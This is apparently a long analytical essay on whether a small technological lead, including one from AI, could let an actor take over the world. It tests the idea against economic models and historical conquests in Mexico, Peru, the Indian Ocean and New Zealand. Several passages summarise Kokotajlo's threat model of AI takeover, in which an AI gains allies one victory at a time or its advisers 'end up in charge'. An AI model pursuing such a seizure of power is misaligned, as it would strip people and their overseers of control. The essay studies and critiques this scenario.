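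Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives, so he originally thought the company would probably fail. He later added that by the time it needed to expand, the company would have better AI from a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. He thought that factories designed after this might reproduce much faster. He still considers success unlikely, because the company would have to keep its monopoly, make the physical technology work and avoid government intervention, even though any government would see that industrial power on this scale could become military power.

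### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

A country whose output grows faster has more to spend on weapons, but it also has to know how to make them. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that countries behind the leader can acquire this knowledge cheaply. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the followers' position the "advantage of backwardness". On this view, followers can save the cost of research, avoid the leader's mistakes and spend the savings on improvements.

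Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this advantage has shrunk greatly since the late nineteenth century because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 of 2006 had 1.7 million and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

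Gilli and Gilli say that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the follower can build up the necessary industry fairly easily and the leader's know-how spreads fairly easily. Both conditions held in the age of the battleship. In 1905 the Japanese navy mostly sailed British-built ships. It bought foreign examples, tested them and improved on them, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Germany also quickly matched HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier designs obsolete. China, by contrast, struggled to imitate the American F-22 stealth fighter, even though it could draw on global trade and large-scale computer spying.

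The Gillis' *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) describes the limits of spying. The Soviet Union obtained blueprints of the supersonic airliner Concorde, but its metallurgy was not good enough to use them. Engineers also leave important details out of their documents. When the US Navy began to refurbish its Trident warheads in the 1990s, it found it could no longer make a material called Fogbank, which the United States had produced in the 1980s. The people who knew how had retired or moved on, and the Navy needed $69 million and more than a decade to recover the method. Former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors drew the lesson that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line the Gillis quote in War on the Rocks.

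In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis apply their claim to the past 150 years and test it by comparing the German battleships with the Chinese fighters. Two cases are not many for a trend of that length, and they differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1900 already had one of the strongest steel and engineering industries in the world, while Chinese aircraft makers in the 1990s started much further behind.

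China has also made progress since 2019, when the Gillis gave its jet engines as their main example of an unsolved problem and mentioned that the engine for its most advanced fighter had exploded during a ground test. Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* describes a photograph of that fighter in what looks like a production aircraft's primer, with exhaust nozzles that match the new engine. If the new engine works, China will have taken roughly two decades from the F-22's entry into service to close this gap, even though the United States was not developing the technology unusually fast. According to FlightGlobal, the Pentagon says that China began testing two next-generation jets in December 2024 and could have them in service by 2035.

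This evidence favours the leader when the follower is far behind, but less so when the lead is only months. The Gillis explain in The Washington Post that stolen information is most valuable to a country that has nearly succeeded and faces one or two remaining problems. The last stages of a project are also the most expensive. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the final 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost. A rival a few months behind already has laboratories, trained staff and a nearly finished product, so it could gain a great deal from a single stolen detail.

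AI models also differ from aircraft in that a trained model is a file of numbers. A thief who copies it has the finished product and does not need to know how to make it. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and would have to steal again whenever the leader trained a better one. Machines that an AI system designed would be more like the F-22, since a rival would have to learn how to manufacture them.

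### Whether a leader could keep its discoveries secret

In 2019, writing for AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive lead even if progress was gradual and many projects took part. He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier, as the Germany of 1939 might have conquered the world of 1910. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead had been, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

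The comparison overstates the leader's advantage. The German army of 1939 would have needed more fuel and spare parts than the world of 1910 could have supplied. Also, no industrial power got 30 years ahead of all the others. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep secrets better than a national economy. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries and its own secret ones. The project with the largest store of secret discoveries is slightly more productive than any single rival, which helps its store grow faster than theirs, even if the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries. He expected people to go on leaking and spying at roughly the present rate, however fast research became, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had needed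 four more years to build an atomic bomb even with spies inside the American project. He also thought the leader could survive for about five years without selling its discoveries, because DeepMind's parent company had already covered losses of about a billion dollars a year. He put the chance that some project would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

One of his figures is too high even on his own assumptions. He wrote that a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times the normal speed, as he assumes, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times the normal speed.

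Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake. He had sometimes measured the lead in secret discoveries and sometimes in time, as if the two rose together. Suppose the leader is 300 discoveries ahead of a rival that makes 100 a year, which puts the leader three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival makes 1,000 discoveries a year and can catch up on those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 3,000 discoveries ahead.

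The store would grow that large by itself if no project shared anything. Each would then speed up along the same path, as in Davidson's equation, and the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get them too. The secret store grows only slightly while everyone's research speeds up, so its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and that such leads were common at the start.

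The length of the lead therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress others can share, and automation could change that. In 2025 Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did the research. Very few people would then know the important secrets, and a rival could not place a human spy among the researchers. He also expected the leader's AI systems to defend it against hackers. This assumes that the leader can control those systems reliably. Automation would also make a successful theft more valuable, because a thief who copied the model would then have the same AI researchers as the leader.

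Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion. Companies would still publish results and sell products. Kokotajlo answered that a human engineer who took apart a new product would need as long as before to understand it. If that takes a year, a follower that relies on copying remains at least a year behind. A year's lag makes little difference at present growth rates, but if output doubled every month, the follower's output would be thousands of times smaller than the leader's.

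Followers would probably have AI systems too, and copying a product should be easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo accepted that AI could speed up copying almost as much as research, but he expected the leader's AI to be far better during the months that mattered. Davidson granted that a country six months behind might find reverse engineering too slow while AI software was improving explosively. But once those improvements ran out, followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new factories and robots took many more years, followers would still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo doubted they would have that long, because he expected the industrial expansion to begin before the software improvements ended.

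Control over chips could keep a follower behind even if it had the same software. Davidson suggests that the most likely way for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries would be to extend the export controls on AI chips already in place in 2025. Such controls do not stop ideas from spreading, and Chinese companies have continued to release models only months behind the American ones. The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how small the lag would have been without them. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model and fewer experiments, so its total research capacity may be much further behind than its best model is.

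The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which Davidson expects to benefit from the innovations of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Like building jet engines, making chips depends on precise machinery and unwritten experience, so the obstacles the Gillis describe probably apply to it too. If growth sped up before China overcame them, the years it needed to build a chip industry could matter more than the months by which its models trailed.

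## Conquest with a small technological lead: Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

A country that leads in technology will usually still be outnumbered by everyone else. The third premise of the argument is that a large enough gap in capability makes up for this. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offers historical evidence that the gap need not be very large. It describes three campaigns of the early sixteenth century in which small Spanish and Portuguese forces, with somewhat better weapons than their enemies, took control of large parts of the world.

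Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* responds to people who doubted that an AI system could seize power. By his account, Grace, Christiano and others argued that an AI would start out in a laboratory with very few resources, so it would need almost godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. If Kokotajlo is right that conquerors can succeed while far weaker than everyone else put together, Christiano's 10,000-fold rise in productivity is more than a small group would need.

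### The three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook account, he had 450 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. But the empire demanded tribute and captives from its neighbours, many of whom hated it. Cortés allied with one of its enemies, the city-state of Tlaxcala, and marched on the capital that November with a few hundred Spaniards and about 6,000 indigenous warriors. The emperor, Moctezuma II, let them in. Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him for several months.

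In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. Cortés left the city, defeated the newcomers and added the survivors to his army. While he was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fled to Tlaxcala with heavy losses. Smallpox, which had probably arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, then spread across the region.

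Cortés began his final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards. Macmillan puts Cortés's indigenous allies at 75,000. Kokotajlo, who took his figures from Wikipedia, gives 80,000 to 200,000 allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The attackers had built 13 small warships to fight on the lake around the city, where the Aztecs had 400 boats. The city surrendered on 13 August.

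Francisco Pizarro landed in Peru in May 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca Empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it had just been through an epidemic and five years of civil war. The emperor Atahualpa, who had won that war, knew where the Spaniards were and invited them to the town of Cajamarca. He had some 40,000 troops nearby and planned to seize the Spaniards' horses and ablest men and kill the rest. Pizarro struck first, ambushing Atahualpa's unarmed retinue and taking him prisoner. He collected a huge ransom and executed Atahualpa in 1533. The Spaniards then allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco, the same year. Their puppet ruler, Manco Inca, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. The Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

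The third campaign took place in the Indian Ocean, which Portuguese ships had first reached in 1498. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese governor from 1509 to 1515, tried to control the ocean's trade by seizing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (De Jesus, 2021) lists the conquests of Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, that year and didn't take Hormuz until two years later. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

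### Winning allies one victory at a time

Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a largely diplomatic process, in which the conqueror persuades people to obey. A small force defeats one rival, recruits allies from the winners and losers, and uses them against the next. None of the three conquerors he discusses had to fight a whole continent. He thinks people who hold the "stronger than everyone combined" view mistakenly imagine all the defenders fighting at once.

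Kokotajlo gives technology only part of the credit. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy that came from experience. The Portuguese had spent about a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before his own expedition and used a similar plan, whereas the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat.

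However, the thought experiment changes more than the soldiers' experience. Kokotajlo himself notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained their first audiences with local rulers by claiming to represent a powerful foreign state. Five hundred local men could not have made that claim or called for more soldiers from Spain. They would also have belonged to an existing faction, which the other factions already had reasons to distrust.

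Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover would not require self-replicating nanobots or any other new physical technology. Better software for drones, missile defence, intelligence and propaganda might be enough. He imagines a war in which people who follow AI advisers defeat people who do not, and the advisers end up in charge. He argues that if Cortés won without being much more cunning than his opponents, an AI could too.

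### How far ahead the Spaniards were

The historian Matthew Restall challenged much of the traditional story in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). In a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he explains why firearms mattered little. The Spaniards had few cannon and no roads to move them on, and humidity often made the powder useless. A soldier with a handgun was lucky to fire one shot before he had to use the gun as a club. Steel swords mattered much more because they were longer and less brittle than the Aztecs' obsidian weapons. A Spaniard could fight for hours, taking only light wounds while killing many opponents.

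The art historian Samuel Edgerton thought Restall underrated cavalry. In a review for Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), he pointed out that the Spaniards had few horses, but their opponents had none and had no effective defence against a charging lancer. Kokotajlo reached a similar view after reading a long history of both conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he ranked horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He put ships last but wondered whether they should be higher, because the small warships on the lake may have been necessary for taking Tenochtitlan.

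These advantages were not overwhelming in battle. Many Spaniards died fighting, and Kokotajlo mentions that many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. But measured in years, the Spanish lead was very long. People in Europe and Asia had fought with iron weapons and on horseback for more than two thousand years, and without contact the Aztecs might have needed as long to develop either. Kokotajlo's description of both societies as medieval hides this difference. The conquests of Mexico and Peru are therefore weak evidence about what a lead of a few months or years can do.

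The Spanish lost some of their lead soon after contact. The Aztecs quickly learned how dangerous cannon and cavalry were, although they never quite mastered the long pikes that might have stopped the horses. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews recent books on the conquests, including one by R. Alan Covey that describes Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. But the Incas were learning during a war, after losing an emperor.

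### Who fought at Tenochtitlan

Restall's later essay for Oxford University Press, *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, states that less than 1 percent of the city's attackers were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many had been subjects of the empire. At the end of June 1521 the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 others, about a tenth of the company then. Tens of thousands of the Spaniards' allies then went home, but they came back in July, when the defenders were losing ground.

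These numbers undermine the idea that a small force overcame a much larger one. If 68 men were a tenth of the Spaniards, there were about 680 Spaniards, and since they made up less than 1 percent of the army, the whole army had more than 68,000 men. By Kokotajlo's figures, the two sides may have been about equal in size. Cortés had recruited enough allies to make up the numbers, so the siege does not show that better weapons beat superior numbers. It is better evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that a small group can win by recruiting others.

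Recent historians would object even to the word "recruiting". Dyck describes a movement called New Conquest History, which holds that indigenous leaders had their own war aims. On this view, the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards to bring down an old enemy. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often proposed the alliances. Stefan Rinke, whom Dyck also reviews, regards the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the region's peoples.

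Restall also denies that the Spaniards controlled Mexico in August 1521. About a thousand of them were in the country, and two indigenous city-states, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, were well placed to take over the region. Another 26 years of campaigns followed, in which indigenous soldiers still outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside. Kokotajlo answers this kind of objection by counting a people as conquered once it has lost its last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences come decades later. This test is reasonable but hard to apply. Nobody in 1521 could know whether Tlaxcala still had such a chance, and the Spaniards might not have survived if it had turned on them.

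Kokotajlo checked his first impressions against a book by William Prescott, who published his histories of the two conquests in the 1840s. Recent historians have been trying to correct Prescott's story of a few resourceful Europeans defeating whole empires, as Dyck's title suggests. Kokotajlo later read more histories and still stood by his essay.

### Smallpox

Many of Kokotajlo's first readers thought he had left out the main cause, disease. The Royal Society of Canada's *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan primarily to the turmoil that smallpox caused. Restall, more cautiously, lists disease, divisions among the indigenous peoples and Spanish steel as the three main causes, and thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing.

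Historians disagree about how many people died in Mexico's smallpox epidemic of 1520. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, Robert McCaa re-examined the Spanish and Nahuatl accounts after another scholar argued that the epidemic was much milder than people believed. McCaa was somewhat sympathetic to this argument at first, but he rejected it because he found misread sources and faulty reasoning. He did agree that the often repeated estimate that half the population died was too high.

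Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found his main allies. It killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs, though probably a larger share of the Aztecs, because their besieged city was crowded and starving. Had the shares been equal, smallpox would not have changed the balance between the two indigenous armies. Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox above 10 percent and perhaps above 50 percent.

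Kokotajlo also argued more generally that even if disease had killed 90 percent of the population, an empire 10,000 times the size of the invading force would still have been 1,000 times its size. A critic answered that a society that loses nine tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because it also loses its chain of command and perhaps its ability to cooperate at all. Kokotajlo thought that about half the population had died by the time of the conquests. He added that the Black Death had killed on a similar scale in Europe, yet small bands of adventurers had not taken over its kingdoms.

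The comparison with the Black Death is only partly convincing, because Europe had no invaders who were largely immune. Most Spaniards had probably caught smallpox as children, so each epidemic made them a larger part of the surviving population. This would have mattered most after the victory, when the Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies who had won it. Kokotajlo suggested this himself. In Peru, disease had done much of its damage before Pizarro arrived. It probably helped to start the civil war, which weakened the empire and gave him allies.

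Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the qualification after reading more history. He pointed out that civil wars and epidemics are common enough that an attacker could wait for one. The qualification still seems worth keeping, because an attacker who has to wait for one needs more than better technology.

### Why the Portuguese took ports

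Kokotajlo's strongest reply about disease was that it did not help Albuquerque, whose opponents had much the same immunities as the Portuguese. The same critic objected that Albuquerque had captured trading ports, not civilisations, and that successful campaigns of this sort are common in history. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was a city-state with many more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. That is a fair point about Malacca, but the large states of India, Persia and China all survived.

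The Portuguese did have an advantage at sea. In 1509, near the Indian port of Diu, they used guns fired from the sides of their ships to defeat a fleet from Mamluk Egypt. De Jesus adds that almost no Asian state apart from China had a European-style navy, so the Portuguese often fought merchants defending themselves. Some Asian ships had no iron nails, so cannon could break them up more easily.

On land, the advantage was smaller and harder to prove. Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about a hundred Portuguese had held Cochin in 1504 against 80,000 attackers. De Jesus puts the numbers at about 130 Portuguese and a small local army against at most 5,000 men. The defenders had better weapons, but he gives more credit to their use of the rivers and swamps around the town, which forced the attackers through narrow openings.

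Albuquerque's failure at Aden shows how much weaker the Portuguese were when their ships could not decide the battle. A later governor, João de Castro, knew this. In 1547 he landed near Broach in western India with about 1,800 men and began to chase a retreating army of 5,000. He turned back when he realised the enemy was drawing him away from his boats, and the enemy refused to fight him near the river.

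By then the technology had also spread. China seized Portuguese cannon, copied them and used them to help defeat a Portuguese fleet in 1522. In 1546 a Portuguese official counted more than 130 smuggled cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin. De Jesus finds some Portuguese superiority in the first decades of the century, mainly at sea, but no proof that it remained by mid-century. The lead lasted perhaps 20 or 30 years, at a time when weapons changed slowly.

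The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority anywhere in the early modern period, according to the publisher's summary on the London Review Bookshop's website. He disputes the "military revolution" thesis, which the Asian Review of Books describes as the claim that Europeans became better at war than other peoples because they fought one another so often. The New York Journal of Books contrasts his view with that of the economic historian Philip Hoffman, who thinks this rivalry gave Europeans better gunpowder weapons and warships. De Jesus's evidence fits Hoffman's view at sea in the early decades and Sharman's on land.

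Sharman's argument weakens Kokotajlo's less than it might seem to, because Kokotajlo's also depends on the European lead having been small. They disagree more about what the Europeans achieved. Sharman thinks much of the supposed Western victory was illusory, and he seems to be right about Asia in 1515. A few fortified ports gave Portugal a share of the Indian Ocean's trade and let it harass its competitors, but Portugal could not give orders to the states inland.

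### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo insisted that he had not picked his cases unfairly. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro and predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period. A short search then led him to Albuquerque. He had found another success, but had not checked how often similar expeditions failed. Kokotajlo also wrote that the conquistadors did not fail many times for each success, whereas Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones.

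Restall's examples include Francisco de Montejo's early attempts to conquer Yucatán, campaigns in the northern mountains of Oaxaca, and the journey of Gonzalo Pizarro and Francisco de Orellana into the Amazon. Dyck's review adds Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the Mexican war who tried to take the northern part of the Inca Empire in 1534 and 1535. Many of the people he had forced to come with him died in the snow while crossing the Andes. By the time he arrived, another Spaniard had already founded a town at Quito.

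Asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo estimated that between six and twelve parties had wandered through the Americas, found little and starved. He gave them little weight because the Aztecs and Incas had the only major empires there. This is partly fair. An expedition that starves in the Amazon or freezes in the Andes is not evidence of whether steel swords can overcome superior numbers, and Alvarado lost Quito to other Spaniards.

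The Maya of Yucatán faced the same invaders, weapons and diseases as the Aztecs and Incas, but Macmillan dates the end of Maya independence to the late seventeenth century. The Maya had no single capital or emperor to seize, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had built roads, tribute systems and habits of obedience that a conqueror could take over. Today's world of separate states is more like Yucatán in this respect, since capturing one government would not give the captor control of the others.

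Spain could also survive its failures. It lost a few hundred men at a time, and no Aztec or Inca fleet could cross the Atlantic to retaliate. If each expedition had a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would have had an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success. The attempts were not independent, because later commanders learned from earlier ones, but this would have improved their chances. A modern state that tried to conquer a nuclear power could not count on surviving repeated failures, because its target could retaliate.

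### How much of the outcome technology explains

Cortés's two battles for Tenochtitlan provide a rough test of what his weapons could do. In 1520 he had steel, horses and cannon, but smallpox had barely begun to spread and most of his later allies had not yet joined him. He lost, and his army barely escaped. In 1521 he won with much the same weapons, tens of thousands more allies and an enemy weakened by disease and hunger. The test is imperfect, since he had also gained more Spaniards and built warships for the lake. Technology got him to Mexico, kept his men alive and made them valuable to the Aztecs' enemies, but the help of those enemies is also needed to explain the city's fall.

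In Peru, technology probably explains the first success better than it explains what followed. Horses, steel and the shock of gunfire helped 168 Spaniards overpower Atahualpa's retinue in one afternoon at Cajamarca. Atahualpa had come unarmed, and his 40,000 soldiers held back once he was a prisoner, so the Spaniards did not have to defeat them. An Inca ruler who knew what had happened to Moctezuma would probably have kept his distance. After Cajamarca, the Spaniards depended on the divisions left by the Inca civil war and on Andean soldiers who fought beside them.

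Technology explains more of the Portuguese success in the Indian Ocean than of the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, because the Portuguese had no epidemic or collapsing empire to help them. They still needed local allies, but their ships and guns account for much of their control of the sea. Theirs was also the only one of the three leads short enough to resemble the one Kokotajlo and Drexler had in mind, and they gained a chain of ports with it.

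## Conquest with a large technological lead: muskets, steamships and machine guns

The Spaniards were thousands of years ahead of the Aztecs and Incas, who had developed their weapons separately. Arguments about AI mostly concern rivals who start nearly level, until one gets something the others lack. Something similar happened in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. Māori tribes, or iwi, had fought one another for generations with the same kinds of wood and stone weapons. Then European traders began to sell muskets, and a few northern tribes got them years before the rest.

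### The Musket Wars

Most of the fighting that followed, which historians call the Musket Wars, took place between 1818 and 1840, according to Keane's *Musket wars*, an entry in New Zealand's online encyclopedia Te Ara. One of the first battles, at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808, went badly for the side with guns. The Ngāpuhi of the far north brought muskets to fight their neighbours, the Ngāti Whātua, who had only hand weapons. According to *Hongi Hika*, on the New Zealand government website NZHistory, the Ngāti Whātua ambushed them and took advantage of the time they needed to reload. Hongi Hika survived but lost an uncle and two brothers. He and Turikātuku, his wife and closest adviser, believed that with enough muskets their people would be unbeatable, according to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*.

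In 1820 a musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Keane. Hongi protected missionaries and European ships, which brought trade to his territory, and he made captives grow potatoes and prepare flax for sale. In 1818 he led a raid that destroyed 50 villages and brought back some 2,000 people to work on the flax. He visited England in 1820, received gifts from King George IV and traded most of them in Sydney for 300 muskets. With these he attacked rivals around Auckland in 1821 and took another 2,000 captives. He used muskets to take captives whose work paid for more muskets, so his lead grew through a feedback loop. Davidson expects an AI leader's output to grow in the same way.

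Between 1821 and 1825 Hongi defeated the Ngāti Pāoa, the Ngāti Maru, the Waikato tribes, the Te Arawa and finally the Ngāti Whātua. He fought them separately. NZHistory notes that muskets were still unreliable, but people who had not yet faced them had heard terrifying stories, and panic helped the Ngāpuhi win many of their battles.

The lead lasted less than a decade. Hongi could attract traders to his own harbours, but he could not stop them from selling muskets elsewhere, and every tribe he threatened had a reason to buy them. In Keane's chronology, Hongi beat the Ngāti Pāoa in 1821 and the Waikato tribes in 1822. But in 1828 the Ngāti Pāoa and one of the Waikato tribes together defeated a Ngāpuhi war party, and in 1832 the Waikato chief Te Wherowhero attacked the Ngāpuhi in the north.

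Other tribes also learned to defend themselves against muskets by rebuilding their fortified villages, called pā. The new design had an outer fence that slowed attackers at close range and an inner fence that defenders fired through from a trench. Some builders hung bundles of green flax to absorb musket balls. The Ngāpuhi were meanwhile running short of men, because their warriors were also their farmers and fishermen. Hongi took 3,000 men on campaign in 1823 but only 350 in 1825, and he died of a gunshot wound in 1828.

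By about 1830 almost every Māori tribe had muskets, and *War, migration, and change*, from the national museum Te Papa, describes uneasy truces between the tribes. NZHistory's *End of the wars* adds that quick victories no longer seemed possible and that tribal economies could not support fighting on such a scale. A few battles followed, the last in 1845.

Keane puts the toll at about 20,000 deaths from direct and indirect causes. Te Ara's *Early population estimates* gives a similar figure of perhaps 700 deaths a year between 1810 and 1840, or 21,000 in total. The population had been around 100,000 in 1769. War caused roughly one death in six between 1810 and 1840, and introduced diseases did more to reduce the population.

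Historians disagree about how much of this the muskets caused. Angela Ballara, whose work NZHistory summarises, argues that the wars would have happened without muskets, because they followed Māori custom and often settled old scores. She and James Belich think the potato contributed more to the bloodshed than the musket. Potatoes fed war parties on long marches, and Keane explains that women and slaves could grow them, whereas custom required men to grow the sweet potato. But Ballara accepts that muskets had an "accelerating effect", according to *The Earlier Musket Wars* on newzealandwars.co.nz. Potatoes also do not explain why the Ngāpuhi often won in the early 1820s but seldom did afterwards.

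The Ngāpuhi, the first tribe to arm with muskets, did not end up ruling the others. They gained revenge and thousands of captives, but tribes that armed later did more to change who held which land. The Waikato drove several peoples from their territory. One of these, the Ngāti Toa, moved south under their leader Te Rauparaha, captured an island with good access to European traders and then conquered much of the South Island. Their advance slowed once their opponents there had muskets too. Some of these gains outlasted the lead in muskets because Britain took over New Zealand in 1840, and its Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they had stood in that year.

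### The invasion of the Chatham Islands

In 1835 the wars reached the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there had banned killing many generations earlier, under a law they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku. That November and December a European ship brought about 900 people from two Māori tribes, the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. Both tribes were originally from Taranaki, where Waikato raids had driven many people south. According to the Māori Affairs Committee's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, the migrants had heard that the islands were attractive and expected little resistance from the Moriori.

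The Moriori fed the newcomers and nursed the many who had arrived sick. When the Māori began to claim the land and kill people, about 1,000 Moriori met to decide what to do. Te Ara's *The British* reports that the younger men wanted to fight and argued that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a sacred covenant. The *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) between the Moriori and the Crown describes a three-day debate that ended with a decision to offer peace and share the islands.

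The invaders killed about 300 people, a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many from European diseases, and only 101 Moriori were left in 1862. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but slavery continued until 1863. In 1870 the Native Land Court awarded more than 97 percent of the land to the Māori, although nearly all of them had gone back to Taranaki by then. The Moriori survived as a people and signed a settlement with the New Zealand government in 2020.

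The invaders had guns, but the Moriori chose not to fight, so the invasion is poor evidence of what guns can do against superior numbers. It is better evidence for the fourth premise, that a victor can turn success into control. Nine hundred people took over a society twice as large and exploited its labour for a generation. They needed no allies, and the government that could have stopped them did nothing until the late 1850s.

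### How much of the world Europeans took

New Zealand was a small part of a much larger expansion. Histories of empire often state that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, traces both figures to a 1973 book by the historian D. K. Fieldhouse, who gave no source for them. Hoffman repeated the calculation and got 83 to 84.4 percent for 1914. For 1800 he got 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia is counted as under their control. He kept the 35 percent figure because it was lower than his own.

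This very broad definition leaves out Antarctica but includes Europe itself, the whole Russian Empire and former colonies that had become independent. The 1914 total therefore includes the United States, which had been independent for more than a century. Subtracting Europe's own 8 percent of the world's land leaves a rise from 27 percent to 76 percent. Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) quotes Hoffman as naming China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as the only real exceptions in 1914, though Ethiopia and Siam had also kept their independence.

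Several European empires and their former colonies each controlled only part of this land, and the strongest of them were about to fight one another.

### Why European weapons improved faster

The industrial revolution had barely begun by 1800, so better factories cannot explain the conquests before then. Hoffman attributes them mainly to gunpowder technology, in which he includes guns, armed ships and fortresses, along with the training and organisation that made them effective. But gunpowder came from China, and armies in Japan, India and the Ottoman Empire also had guns. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* argues that Europeans pushed the technology further because military competition in western Europe resembled a winner-take-all tournament. In Hoffman's view, military competition alone does not explain the difference.

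In his model, two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each must first pay a fixed cost to set up an army and a tax system. They then choose how much military effort to make, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the combined effort. If a unit of effort costs one ruler c₁ and the other c₂, each ruler's best choice leads to:

combined effort = P / (c₁ + c₂)

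Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs each ruler 1. Together they exert 50 units of effort, and each can expect to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost. If a unit costs the second ruler 3, because he finds it harder to raise taxes, their combined effort falls to 25. The second ruler's chance of winning drops to a quarter and his expected gain to 6.25. If the fixed cost is 10, he will stay out, and there will be no war.

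Hoffman adds that armies learn by fighting, so weapons improve fastest where rulers fight often and spend heavily. This requires evenly matched rivals, a valuable prize to fight over, rulers who can collect taxes easily, and enemies against whom guns are useful. Western Europe met these conditions for centuries. Chinese emperors usually had no rival of similar strength, and their most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use. Japan stopped improving its guns after its wars ended in the early seventeenth century. Indian rulers fought often in the eighteenth century, but Hoffman thinks they found it much harder to raise money.

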